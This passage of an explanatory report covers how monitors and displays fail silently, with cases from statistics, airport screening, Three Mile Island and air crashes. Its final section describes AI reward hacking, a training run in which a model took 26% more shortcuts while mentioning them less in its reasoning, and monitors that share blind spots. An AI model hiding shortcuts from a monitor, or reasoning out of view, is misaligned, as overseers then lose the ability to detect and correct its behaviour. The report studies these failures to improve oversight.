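The number of confirmed harms is more informative. Operators who reviewed every alarm and recognised every harm would confirm about 180 a month instead of 270, a difference too large to be chance. But they would see the same decline if the agents had caused a third fewer harms, so they can't tell from the alarms alone whether the monitor has got worse or the agents have become safer.

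### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The cheapest drift detectors compare recent inputs with a reference set from the original test, without needing to know which cases were harmful. The population stability index, which is common in industry, sorts the values of a feature into bins. If a bin held a share q of the reference cases and holds a share p of the recent ones, the index is the sum over all bins of

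(p − q) × ln(p/q).

The index is zero if the shares are identical, and a common alert threshold is 0.2. If database commands rose from 10% to 20% of all actions, the index for a simple split into database and other commands would be 0.08. A rise to 30% would give 0.27 and trigger an alert.

Small samples can trigger alerts by chance. With 50 cases in ten equal bins, each bin should hold five, but some will easily hold two or nine. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured this by simulating 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift. With 50 cases a day, the index raised an alert on all 30 days. With 150 cases, it raised one on about 12 days, and with 200, on fewer than two. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative curves, averaged less than one false alert in 30 days at every sample size.

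A detector that raises few false alerts can still miss most real shifts. In Singh's simulations, a method called maximum mean discrepancy raised almost no false alerts, but it also detected almost none of the real shifts. Singh credits a standard correction for multiple tests with reducing false alerts, but the counts in the detailed results are identical with and without it, perhaps because the software had already applied a correction.

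### Tests that allow continuous checking

An ordinary statistical test limits the chance of a false alarm for a single look at the data. If a team repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on fresh data every day, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however long it lasts.

One approach treats the test as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The tester starts with a wealth of 1. Each new case gets a score, such as the monitor's confidence, and a rank p, the share of reference cases that score no higher. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and averages one half. The tester then multiplies the wealth by

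1 + η(p − ½),

where η is the size and direction of the bet. Without drift, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check it after every case and raise an alarm at 20.

With a bet of η = 1, a case that ranks at 0.8 multiplies the wealth by 1.3. If drift began immediately and every case ranked at 0.8, the alarm would sound after 12 cases. But if the tester kept betting through 100 normal cases first, the wealth would typically fall to about 0.01, and the same drift would then take about 29 cases to detect.

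When the ranks come from comparing cases with one another in this way, the wealth is called a conformal martingale. Standard versions rank each case among all those seen so far, so cases from after a change gradually enter the comparison and make later ones look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on a version that keeps the reference set fixed and deducts a small amount from each bet to allow for errors in that set. Its method divides the initial wealth among many bettors who start at different times, so that some remains if the change comes late. On simulated data and corrupted photographs, when the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases, the method detected it two to five times faster than earlier conformal martingales.

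The guarantee assumes that, without drift, the cases are independent draws from the same distribution. An agent's consecutive actions in one session often resemble each other, so a test on individual actions could raise more false alarms than the guarantee allows. *WATCH* (2025) develops a weighted form of these tests for deployed AI. It also describes earlier work that runs several tests on different sets of features to help diagnose a change.

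### Drift alerts that engineers silence

Even a perfect test for changed inputs would alert people to harmless changes. In the worked example, a new programming language would trigger an alert whether or not the monitor still caught 90% of harmful actions. Such alerts would be correct about the inputs but would often require no action, which is enough to cause alarm fatigue.

Engineers who run machine-learning systems already struggle with false-positive alerts, which were the most commonly discussed difficulty with data errors in the interview study *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022). Teams often placed alerts on every input and output column, and these went off even when the model was performing adequately. One engineer described people "getting bombed with these alerts", and others dreaded their 7- or 14-day shifts on call. Some teams silenced alerts, at the risk of missing real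 drops in performance.

One company was building a tool to reduce noisy alerts, using records of which alerts engineers had acted on. Such a tool could learn to suppress alerts that matter, because engineers with alarm fatigue ignore those too. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, still lists alert fatigue as an open problem. It also lists distinguishing real shifts from seasonal changes and noise, and linking detected shifts to a model's performance.

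### Audits of labelled cases

To tell whether a change matters, someone has to label which cases were harmful. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a conformal martingale that uses such labels to detect concept drift, which a test on inputs alone can miss. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) instead presents a method that tests whether a model's performance has become significantly worse than it was on the training data. In experiments, the method showed promise in separating harmful shifts from benign ones, and it allowed for delayed labels.

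Labels track the false-positive rate well because harmless cases are plentiful. Sensitivity is much harder to measure when harms are rare. If auditors in the worked example checked 500 random silent actions a day, they would find a missed harm about every 19 days at 90% sensitivity and about every 5 days at 60%. If each review costs 1, the audit would cost 500 a day, which is more than the 300 a day in additional missed harms caused by that drop in sensitivity.

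### Planting 20 test cases

A company can measure sensitivity with much less effort by planting known harmful cases in the stream and counting how many the monitor flags. For coding agents, these could be records of destructive commands that never run.

Suppose the company plants 20 cases a day and warns its staff if the monitor catches 14 or fewer. At 90% sensitivity, the monitor should catch 18 on average, and the binomial distribution gives about a 1% chance that it catches 14 or fewer. At 60% sensitivity, that chance is about 87%. The rule would therefore give a false warning about once every three months and would detect a drop to 60% within two days about 98% of the time.

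It is worse at detecting a small decline. The table compares it with a rule that pools five days of planted cases, 100 in total, and warns if the monitor catches 82 or fewer.

| True sensitivity | Chance of warning, 14 or fewer of 20 | Chance of warning, 82 or fewer of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1% |
| 80% | 20% | 73% |
| 70% | 58% | Over 99% |
| 60% | 87% | Over 99% |

The company could use the daily rule to catch sudden failures and the pooled one to catch gradual decline.

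These figures are valid only if the planted cases are independent and as hard to detect as real harms. Twenty versions of the same deletion command could all be caught or all be missed, and they would not test whether leaked passwords are detected. After an update, the agent may also cause harm in ways that no planted case represents.

The company must also decide whether to show operators the planted cases. Doing so would let the company measure the operators' performance too, but would give them about 18 more alarms a day to review. The interface must leave the planted cases out of its statistics. Otherwise "9 of 509 alarms were correct" would become "27 of 527", making real alarms look almost three times as reliable as they are.

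### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have long used threat image projection to test baggage screeners. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. It then shows the screener whether they found the planted image, missed it or raised an alarm on a bag without one, as *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes. At many airports, screeners who find too few of the planted images must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

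The planted images are also meant to keep screeners alert, because people often miss things they rarely see. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports that participants in a simulated video surveillance experiment missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, provides the best evidence that scores on planted images reflect how well screeners detect real threats. It compares results from 1.2 million planted images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, with results from 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners whose scores on planted images were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. The study did not test whether the planted images improved screeners' performance.

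Screeners found 79% of the covert items but a larger share of the planted images, so scores on planted images overstated how well they detected real items. Some planted images are easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% of the images looked artificial or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those inside a bag. A company that wrote its planted cases by hand could likewise end up measuring how well its monitor recognises artificial examples rather than real ones.

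Planted cases can also become less informative over time. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, average scores rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had seen the same images before. As scores approached the maximum, they became less useful for telling screeners apart. Distinguishing screeners with a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum, took 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images once the average score nears 90%. They also warn that a screener may assume a bag is safe when the system reports that it contains no planted image.

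The testing programme itself can stop without anyone noticing. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had switched off threat image projection for an extended period because of software problems on new X-ray machines. Nearly 14% of US airports reported no results in the 2013 fiscal year, and the TSA had no process for checking that every airport had submitted its data. GAO later recorded its recommendation on submitting results as implemented.

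The audit also reports that screeners did worse in covert tests run by a contractor at 40 airports than in earlier tests of the same kind run by local staff. Officials suspected that local testers had trouble keeping the tests secret, and several airports struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

### How slowly people notice a declining aid

Without such tests, operators would have to notice drift from experience. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave 80 people an aid for judging whether an image contained more blue or more orange. For half of them, the aid's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% in 10-point steps over 300 trials. Their reported trust did not change significantly. When the aid disagreed with their first answer, the rate at which they switched to its answer fell by only about 3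 percentage points per step. Their final answers became less accurate as the aid did.

These participants didn't learn whether their answers were right, but feedback may not solve the problem. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the gradual change with feedback after every trial, and trust still did not follow the aid's accuracy. People who started when the aid was accurate trusted it more throughout than those who started when it was poor.

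Larger and more sudden changes are easier to notice. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed experiments in which students classified ships with an aid, learned after each case whether the aid had been right, and estimated its future accuracy. In one experiment, the aid's accuracy dropped from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 cases. Among students whose estimates clearly fitted one model best, that model assumed no learning for 47% of students after the drop to 70%, 26% after the drop to 50% and 4% after the drop to 30%.

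The most successful model overall combined a slow and a fast form of learning. In both, the estimate r changes after each case according to

new r = old r + α(outcome − old r),

where the outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. People use the slow estimate unless the fast one differs from it by enough to suggest a change. The average slow rate was between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the experiment. At a rate of 0.01, someone who believed that the aid was 90% accurate would still estimate about 83% after 40 cases at 70%.

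Operators of AI agents, who get less feedback than these students did, would probably learn even more slowly.

### Displays for drift

The table shows four ways an interface could display possible drift in the worked example. User studies have tested a display similar to the notice about unfamiliar cases, while the evidence listed for the other three comes from related displays.

| Display | Example | Main weakness | Evidence from users |
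|---|---|---|---|
| Date and conditions of last validation | "Tested 3 August with agent version 4. Now running version 5." | Doesn't show whether accuracy changed | Indirect, from statements of confidence in a forecast |
| Current sensitivity with an interval | "18 of 20 planted cases caught today (68% to 99%)" | Covers only the kinds of harm planted | Indirect, from error bars |
| Control chart | Daily catches, with a warning line at 14 | Needs regular planted cases | Indirect, from a log of changes |
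| Notice that cases lie outside the tested range | "30% of today's actions use a language absent from the test" | Unfamiliar cases may be harmless | Direct, from health apps |

A test's date can mislead on its own, because a month-old test may still be valid if nothing has changed, and yesterday's is out of date if the agent was updated overnight. The date therefore needs the agent version and the kinds of task tested beside it, as a certified alarm rate does. In Padilla and colleagues' forecasting experiments, people responded to a statement about the quality of a forecast but disagreed about what it implied.

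The interval for current sensitivity prevents operators from reading too much into one day's result. A monitor that catches 18 of 20 cases in a day could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If it caught 180 of 200 over ten days, pooling those results would narrow the interval to about 85% to 94%, but the pooled figure would take longer to reflect a sudden drop. Since many readers misunderstand error bars, the interface should show the count too.

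A control chart plots each day's result against the limits expected from chance, so people can see a gradual decline without remembering last month's figures. Operators may still fail to use it. *Supporting dynamic change detection* tested a display that listed recent changes for people monitoring a simulated airspace. Those with the list missed 14.9% of critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier study had found a benefit. Although a list of events differs from a control chart, the result is a reason to add an explicit warning when a limit is crossed.

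People may particularly need help with unfamiliar cases. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people followed a model more on cases unlike its training data, where it performed worse. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) tested a remedy in an online study of health apps, displaying a score based on whether the data resembled what the model had seen before. Participants trusted low-scoring predictions less and were less willing to base a medical decision on them.

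That caution suits a patient who can see a doctor instead. But the same notice could lead an operator overseeing AI agents to trust the monitor less and dismiss its alarms about unfamiliar actions. When the monitor raises no alarm about an unfamiliar action, the operator has more reason than usual to look at it. The notice should therefore explain separately what it means when the monitor raises an alarm and when it doesn't.

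## Instruments that failed while looking normal

Besides drifting, a signal can fail completely while its display still looks normal. Official investigators have reconstructed several cases of this in nuclear power and aviation, and engineers in both fields have developed displays that reveal such failures.

### A light that showed the command

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident but stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reports that the system lost about 32,000 gallons (121,000 litres) of water in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of its capacity.

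No instrument measured the valve's position. A light on the control panel showed only whether the electric power that opened the valve was on. When the power went off, the operators assumed the valve had shut. The plant had installed this light after the valve had stuck open a year earlier.

At plants with the same make of reactor, such valves had stuck open about 3 times in 150 openings, or 2%. The light would have gone out whether or not the valve closed, so it gave the operators no reason to think the valve was any less likely to be stuck open. Shutting a backup valve in the same line would have stopped the leak.

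The operators also misjudged how much water was left. They relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to prevent boiling. As water boiled in the reactor, steam pushed the remaining water into this tank, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators feared that the system would fill completely, so they cut the flow from the emergency pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that leaving the pumps on would have prevented damage to the core even with the valve stuck open.

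Other readings could have revealed the open valve. The pipe below it reached 285°F (141°C), and one emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But a small leak had often kept the pipe near 200°F, and the shift supervisor thought the valve had opened only briefly and the pipe was still cooling. An alarm for high water in the building's sump sounded after 11 minutes, but more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind.

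Within three weeks, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told plant owners in *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) to identify other signs of an open valve, such as the temperature of the discharge pipe. It later called for valve position indicators in control rooms, according to its *Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. These indicators can work by detecting the sound of escaping steam. In tests described in *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position*, sensors on six types of valve picked up 100 to 1,000 times more noise when the valve was open than when it was shut.

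### A stall warning that fell silent

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigator, the autopilot then disconnected and one of the two co-pilots on duty raised the nose. The Airbus A330 climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

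The aircraft measured this angle, called the angle of attack, but did not display it. The pilots heard a spoken "Stall" warning when the angle passed a threshold. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that the pilots never mentioned it.

Then the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots (111 km/h). The angle sensors need enough airflow to work, so when all three airspeed measurements are below 60 knots, the A330's computers treat the angle readings as invalid and disable the stall warning to prevent false alarms. The warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, at an angle that soon averaged about 40 degrees. After that, it came and went. Lowering the nose, which was the correct response, could raise the airspeed above 60 knots and set off the warning again, while raising the nose could silence it.

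The captain had been resting and returned to the cockpit at about the time the warning first stopped. BEA considers that the warning's repeated starts and stops added to his confusion. Silence could mean that there was no stall or that the computers had no valid data, and nothing in the cockpit showed which.

The original fault was also hard to identify. The computers had detected and rejected the inconsistent airspeeds, but the on-screen messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and reappeared several times. BEA believes its return made it more credible, since pilots would expect the bars to appear only when they were valid. At times the bars indicated that the pilots should raise the nose.

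A clear notice that the stall warning was unavailable might not have saved the flight. The crew had not responded to the warning while it worked, perhaps because earlier, shorter warnings had seemed false. BEA thinks that by the time the warning stopped, only an exceptionally decisive crew that understood the situation might have recovered. BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring a display of the angle of attack, which would have given the pilots direct evidence of the stall. Flying reports that BEA also called for a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds. The European certification standard for large aeroplanes now requires a stall warning to continue until the angle of attack falls back to about where the warning started.

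### A disagreement that nobody saw

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, and the left one read about 21 degrees too high. According to Malaysiakini, a repair company in Florida had miscalibrated it, and there were strong indications that Lion Air's maintenance staff had not tested it when they installed it. A system called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when the angle seemed too steep, used only one sensor at a time. On this flight it used the faulty one and pushed the nose down repeatedly.

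Comparing the two angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors would have exposed the fault. The 737 MAX was supposed to display "AOA DISAGREE" when they differed, but AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that Indonesia's accident investigators found the alert had not been correctly enabled. Boeing's software had tied it to an optional AOA display, so it did not work on aircraft without that option.

The pilots had other signs of trouble. The aircraft uses the angle of attack to correct its airspeed and altitude readings, so these also differed between the captain's and first officer's sides. As on Flight 447, the crew could see some of the effects but not their common cause.

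The missing message may have mattered more on the previous flight. The same sensor had caused similar problems then, but a different crew landed safely and reported what they had seen. The Indonesian investigators found that the missing message contributed to the engineer's failure to fix the fault before the aircraft flew again. During the accident, one more message could have distracted the pilots from the more urgent procedure for unreliable airspeed. An alert about a faulty sensor can therefore help the people who maintain it even when the operator has no time to use the alert.

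Boeing later changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a wrong reading. Boeing also limited how far the system can move the controls, so that pilots can override it. A disagreement between the sensors now keeps MCAS from activating, whether or not the pilots notice a message.

### Displaying missing and invalid data

The relief valve needed separate indicators for the command and the valve's position. A panel that showed "close command sent" beside "valve open" would have made the contradiction obvious. A stop button for an AI agent likewise needs separate indicators for "stop command sent" and "agent stopped".

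Many aircraft displays replace an invalid reading with a failure flag. This prevents the pilot from relying on a frozen number, but it also removes information that might still be useful. If two sensors disagree, one of them may be right, so showing both values with a warning can be better than showing neither.

The table applies these ideas to an oversight interface. If the interface showed only an empty list of alarms, the first three situations would look identical.

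| Situation | Suggested display | What the operator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor checked recent actions and flagged none | "No alarms. Last check 10 seconds ago." | Harm is less likely, subject to the monitor's miss rate |
| No results are arriving | "No data since 14:32" | Nothing about actions after 14:32 |
| Monitor received unreadable records | "Invalid input. Actions not checked." | Nothing about those actions |
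| Two monitors give different results | Both results, marked "disagree" | At least one is wrong |

Each message needs its own symbol as well as its own wording. Colour alone is a poor choice because some operators can't distinguish red from green. The neutral state shouldn't be green, since showing a green light without data repeats the mistake at Three Mile Island.

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assess control rooms using the agency's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700). The guidelines call for a distinct change in the display when a sensor or instrument fails, so that operators don't mistake invalid data for the plant's real condition. They also recommend marking the quality of important data, for example as valid, invalid or unvalidated. "Unvalidated" is useful for a reading that may be right but that the system couldn't check. The current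 revision, from July 2020, incorporates an NRC study of degraded interfaces that drew on experiments, plant operating experience and failures of digital equipment.

These labels cover only part of the problem. The pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island was measuring the level in its tank, so a sensor check could have marked the reading "valid". The operators mistook that level for a measure of the water in the whole system. An interface should therefore also state what a signal measures and when that measurement stops being a good substitute for what the operator wants to know.

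### Heartbeat signals

An interface can display "no data" only if it can detect that expected data hasn't arrived. A heartbeat makes this possible. It is a short message that a device sends at fixed intervals, even when it has nothing to report. If the messages stop, the interface replaces "no alarms" with "no data".

The designer has to decide how many missing messages should trigger a warning. Suppose a monitor sends a heartbeat message every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day, and the network loses 1% of them at random. If one missing message triggered a warning, the operator would get about 86 false warnings a day. Requiring three in a row would reduce this to about one every four months and still reveal a crash within 30 seconds. Real networks often lose several messages together, so the designer should check the rule against records from the actual network.

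A heartbeat is more important for an accurate monitor than for a noisy one. The monitor in the worked example flags about 5% of actions, so the chance that 100 actions in a row will pass without an alarm is only about 0.5%. An attentive operator might notice such a silence. With the rates Anthropic measured for its two-stage monitor, the chance is about 62%, so an operator could learn almost nothing from the same silence about whether the monitor was running.

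A heartbeat shows only that one part of a system can send messages. Even so, the part that makes the judgements may have stopped or may be receiving empty records. A planted test case checks more of the system, because the test succeeds only if the monitor reads the case, judges it and raises an alarm.

### Comparing redundant sensors

A system with two sensors can detect a disagreement but can't identify the faulty sensor from the readings alone. A third sensor lets the system use the two that agree, provided only one has failed.

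Suppose each of three airspeed probes fails on 1 flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, at least two probes fail on about 3 flights in a million. But if one failure in ten comes from a cause that blocks all three probes at once, such as ice, all three fail on 1 flight in 10,000, which is more than 30 times as often. A fourth identical probe would hardly change that figure.

Flight 447 had three airspeed measurements, but all its probes were exposed to the same ice crystals, so they could fail together. A backup is more useful if it works on a different principle, such as an acoustic sensor used to check an electrical signal from a valve. Similar AI monitors can also fail together, which limits the value of using a panel of them.

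### A limit on navigation error

Besides comparing measurements, a satellite navigation receiver can calculate how large its error might be. Aviation standards set a maximum integrity risk, which Inside GNSS's *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* defines as the probability that the position error exceeds a limit without a timely warning. This alert limit is much larger for an aircraft in cruise than for one approaching a runway. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* uses limits of 50 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally.

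The receiver can't measure its actual error, because that would require knowing its true position. It instead calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should almost never exceed. If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

protection level = K × σ,

where K depends on the permitted risk. For a risk of 1 in 10 million, K is about 5.33. If σ is 6 metres, the vertical protection level is 32 metres, and the pilot can continue. If σ is 10 metres, the protection level is 53 metres and the receiver warns the pilot, even though the actual error may be only 2 metres.

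This formula covers ordinary noise, like the half-degree margin on the greenhouse thermometer, but not a faulty satellite, which is more like a stuck thermometer. To deal with faults, the receiver needs extra measurements. It can calculate its position and the time from four satellites. A fifth lets it check whether the measurements are consistent, and a sixth usually lets it identify a faulty satellite.

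One method recalculates the position without each satellite in turn. Suppose satellite k is faulty. The position calculated without it contains only ordinary noise, so its error is almost certainly below Kₖσₖ, where σₖ is the standard deviation of that calculation. If the two positions differ by no more than a threshold Tₖ, the error in the full position is almost certainly below

Tₖ + Kₖσₖ.

The receiver makes this calculation for every satellite and for ordinary noise, and uses the largest result as its protection level. If any difference exceeds its threshold, the receiver excludes the suspect satellite or warns the pilot.

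The multiplier can be smaller here because satellite faults are rare. If the chance of a fault is 1 in 100,000, the bound may fail in 1 fault out of 100 and still meet a target of 1 in 10 million. That gives a Kₖ of about 2.6. With a threshold of 12 metres and a σₖ of 6 metres, the bound is about 28 metres. If another satellite drops out of view and σₖ rises to 16 metres, the bound rises to about 54 metres, above the 50-metre limit. (Real receivers divide the permitted risk among all the possible faults, which makes the multipliers somewhat larger.)

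The receiver would then warn the pilot that a fault could cause a dangerous error without being detected, even if every satellite was working. An airspeed display built on the same principle would have to warn the crew when it could no longer check its readings, before any reading was known to be wrong.

The guarantee still depends on assumptions. Large errors may be more common than a normal distribution predicts, so engineers use a wider distribution. The method above also assumes that only one satellite is faulty at a time, so an attacker who can alter several measurements together may make them agree on a false position. Designers of most AI monitors don't have an error model good enough for a similar guarantee, but they can still compare an estimate of possible error with the limit for a particular task.

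### Displays built around physical relations

Operators can also find faulty sensors by checking whether their readings are physically consistent. Suppose flow meters show water entering a tank at 5 litres a second and leaving at 3. The volume should rise by 2 litres a second. If the level gauge shows a rise of only 1 litre a second, either the tank is leaking or at least one reading is wrong.

Conventional control panels give each sensor its own indicator and leave the operator to make this comparison. A display that follows ecological interface design shows the relations directly, for example by drawing the inflow, outflow and change in volume so that an imbalance stands out. Such a display needs enough sensors. If the tank had no outflow meter, a computer could calculate the outflow from the other two readings as 5 − 1 = 4 litres a second, but the display would then balance whether or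 not the gauge was right.

Reising examined this dependence on sensors in a 1999 thesis, *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*. Reising and Penelope Sanderson, who had supervised the thesis, then reported an experiment comparing an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Each display had either a full set of sensors or only the minimum it needed. Earlier studies of ecological displays had assumed that all the necessary data would be available and reliable.

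Participants diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the full set of sensors. With the minimum set, their performance fell more sharply on the ecological display than on the conventional one. They then did slightly worse with the ecological display, though that difference could have been due to chance.

The tank example suggests that when a display calculates missing values from a few sensors, one faulty reading can distort several parts of the picture, and the operator has fewer independent readings to check it against. A designer who combines signals into a single picture should therefore mark which values are measured and which are calculated, and let the operator open the original readings. Adding an independent sensor may help more than redrawing the display.

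## AI monitors that fail without visible signs

At Three Mile Island, engineers could fix the misleading light by adding a sensor for the valve's position. AI oversight often has no such physical quantity to measure. A program can check whether a file still exists, but no sensor can detect whether the user wanted it deleted or whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule. Operators have to judge these from the agent's actions, its written reasoning and a monitor's verdict on both. That verdict can be wrong even when the monitor runs normally, reads valid records and sends its heartbeat on time.

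### Reasoning as a signal

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) showed that a second model could read this text to catch reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in its task, such as by making a program pass its tests without doing what the program is for. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs, and the monitor could be weaker than the model it watched.

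An agent produces its own chain of thought, and training shapes how it does so. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that monitoring this reasoning may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracked the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

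One such property is the need to write difficult reasoning down. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out any working, even when the problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A short, harmless-looking trace is therefore weaker evidence than before that the agent did no other reasoning.

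### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

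The table combines these figures for a model that starts with 100 shortcuts. It assumes the number of shortcuts grew in line with their signs in the solutions.

| Measure | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms (start = 100) | 100 | 39 | −61% |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | −10% |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 | About four times as many |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 | +26% |

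The model was taking more shortcuts than before, but a dashboard that counted hacking-related terms would have shown a large improvement, and one that counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have shown a smaller one. Both counts would have been accurate about the text.

In a comparable run after Google removed the grader's view of the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model write less about its shortcuts, though it doesn't establish that it also made the model take more of them. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures may not apply to other training runs. Anthropic has this problem too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists the exposure of reasoning to grading pressure among the topics of the company's August 2026 report.

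Planted test cases might not have revealed the change either. If they were old transcripts in which a model openly discussed a shortcut, the monitor would have caught them as reliably as before.

### Monitors with the same blind spot

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier AI agent typically monitors another. Different monitors may make the same errors, as AI judges on a panel may, so a second monitor may add little protection while making the first look more reliable.

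Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many of a second catch carry the mark. An organisation could estimate the number of harmful actions from two monitors in the same way:

estimated total = (caught by first × caught by second) / caught by both.

Suppose the agents in the worked example cause 1,000 harms over 100 days, each of two monitors catches 900, and reviewers recognise every harm that either monitor flags. If the monitors' errors are independent, both catch the same 810 harms, exactly one catches another 180, and neither catches the last 10. The formula estimates the total as 900 × 900 / 810 = 1,000, which is correct.

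Now suppose neither monitor can recognise 80 of the harms, perhaps because those harms involve a type of database that both models misunderstand. Each monitor still catches 900, all from the other 920. The monitors then have about 880 catches in common, and the formula gives an estimated total of only 920 harms. The organisation would conclude that it was missing almost nothing.

The number of harms that only one monitor catches would fall from 180 to about 40, while the number that both miss would rise from 10 to about 80. An interface that showed only disagreements would make the pair with the shared blind spot look better.

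### Passing checks and confident reviewers

People can sometimes provide the independent check that a second model doesn't. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well they do this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had an error that the automatic checks caught in another two. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but still passed the checks.

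Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. They submitted code with the other 43 unfixed, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for missed ones in the first round of tasks, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. The share of defects that participants fixed varied far more, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A supervisor would have learned little from these ratings about which code was sound.

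In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, but only 35 cases produced evidence that could expose the defect. In five of those 35, the participant saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that this can look like verification without providing an independent judgement of where the code might fail.

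After seeing their first-round results, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, although their confidence hardly changed. Some of the improvement may come from practice or from suspecting a trap. An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from just six people.

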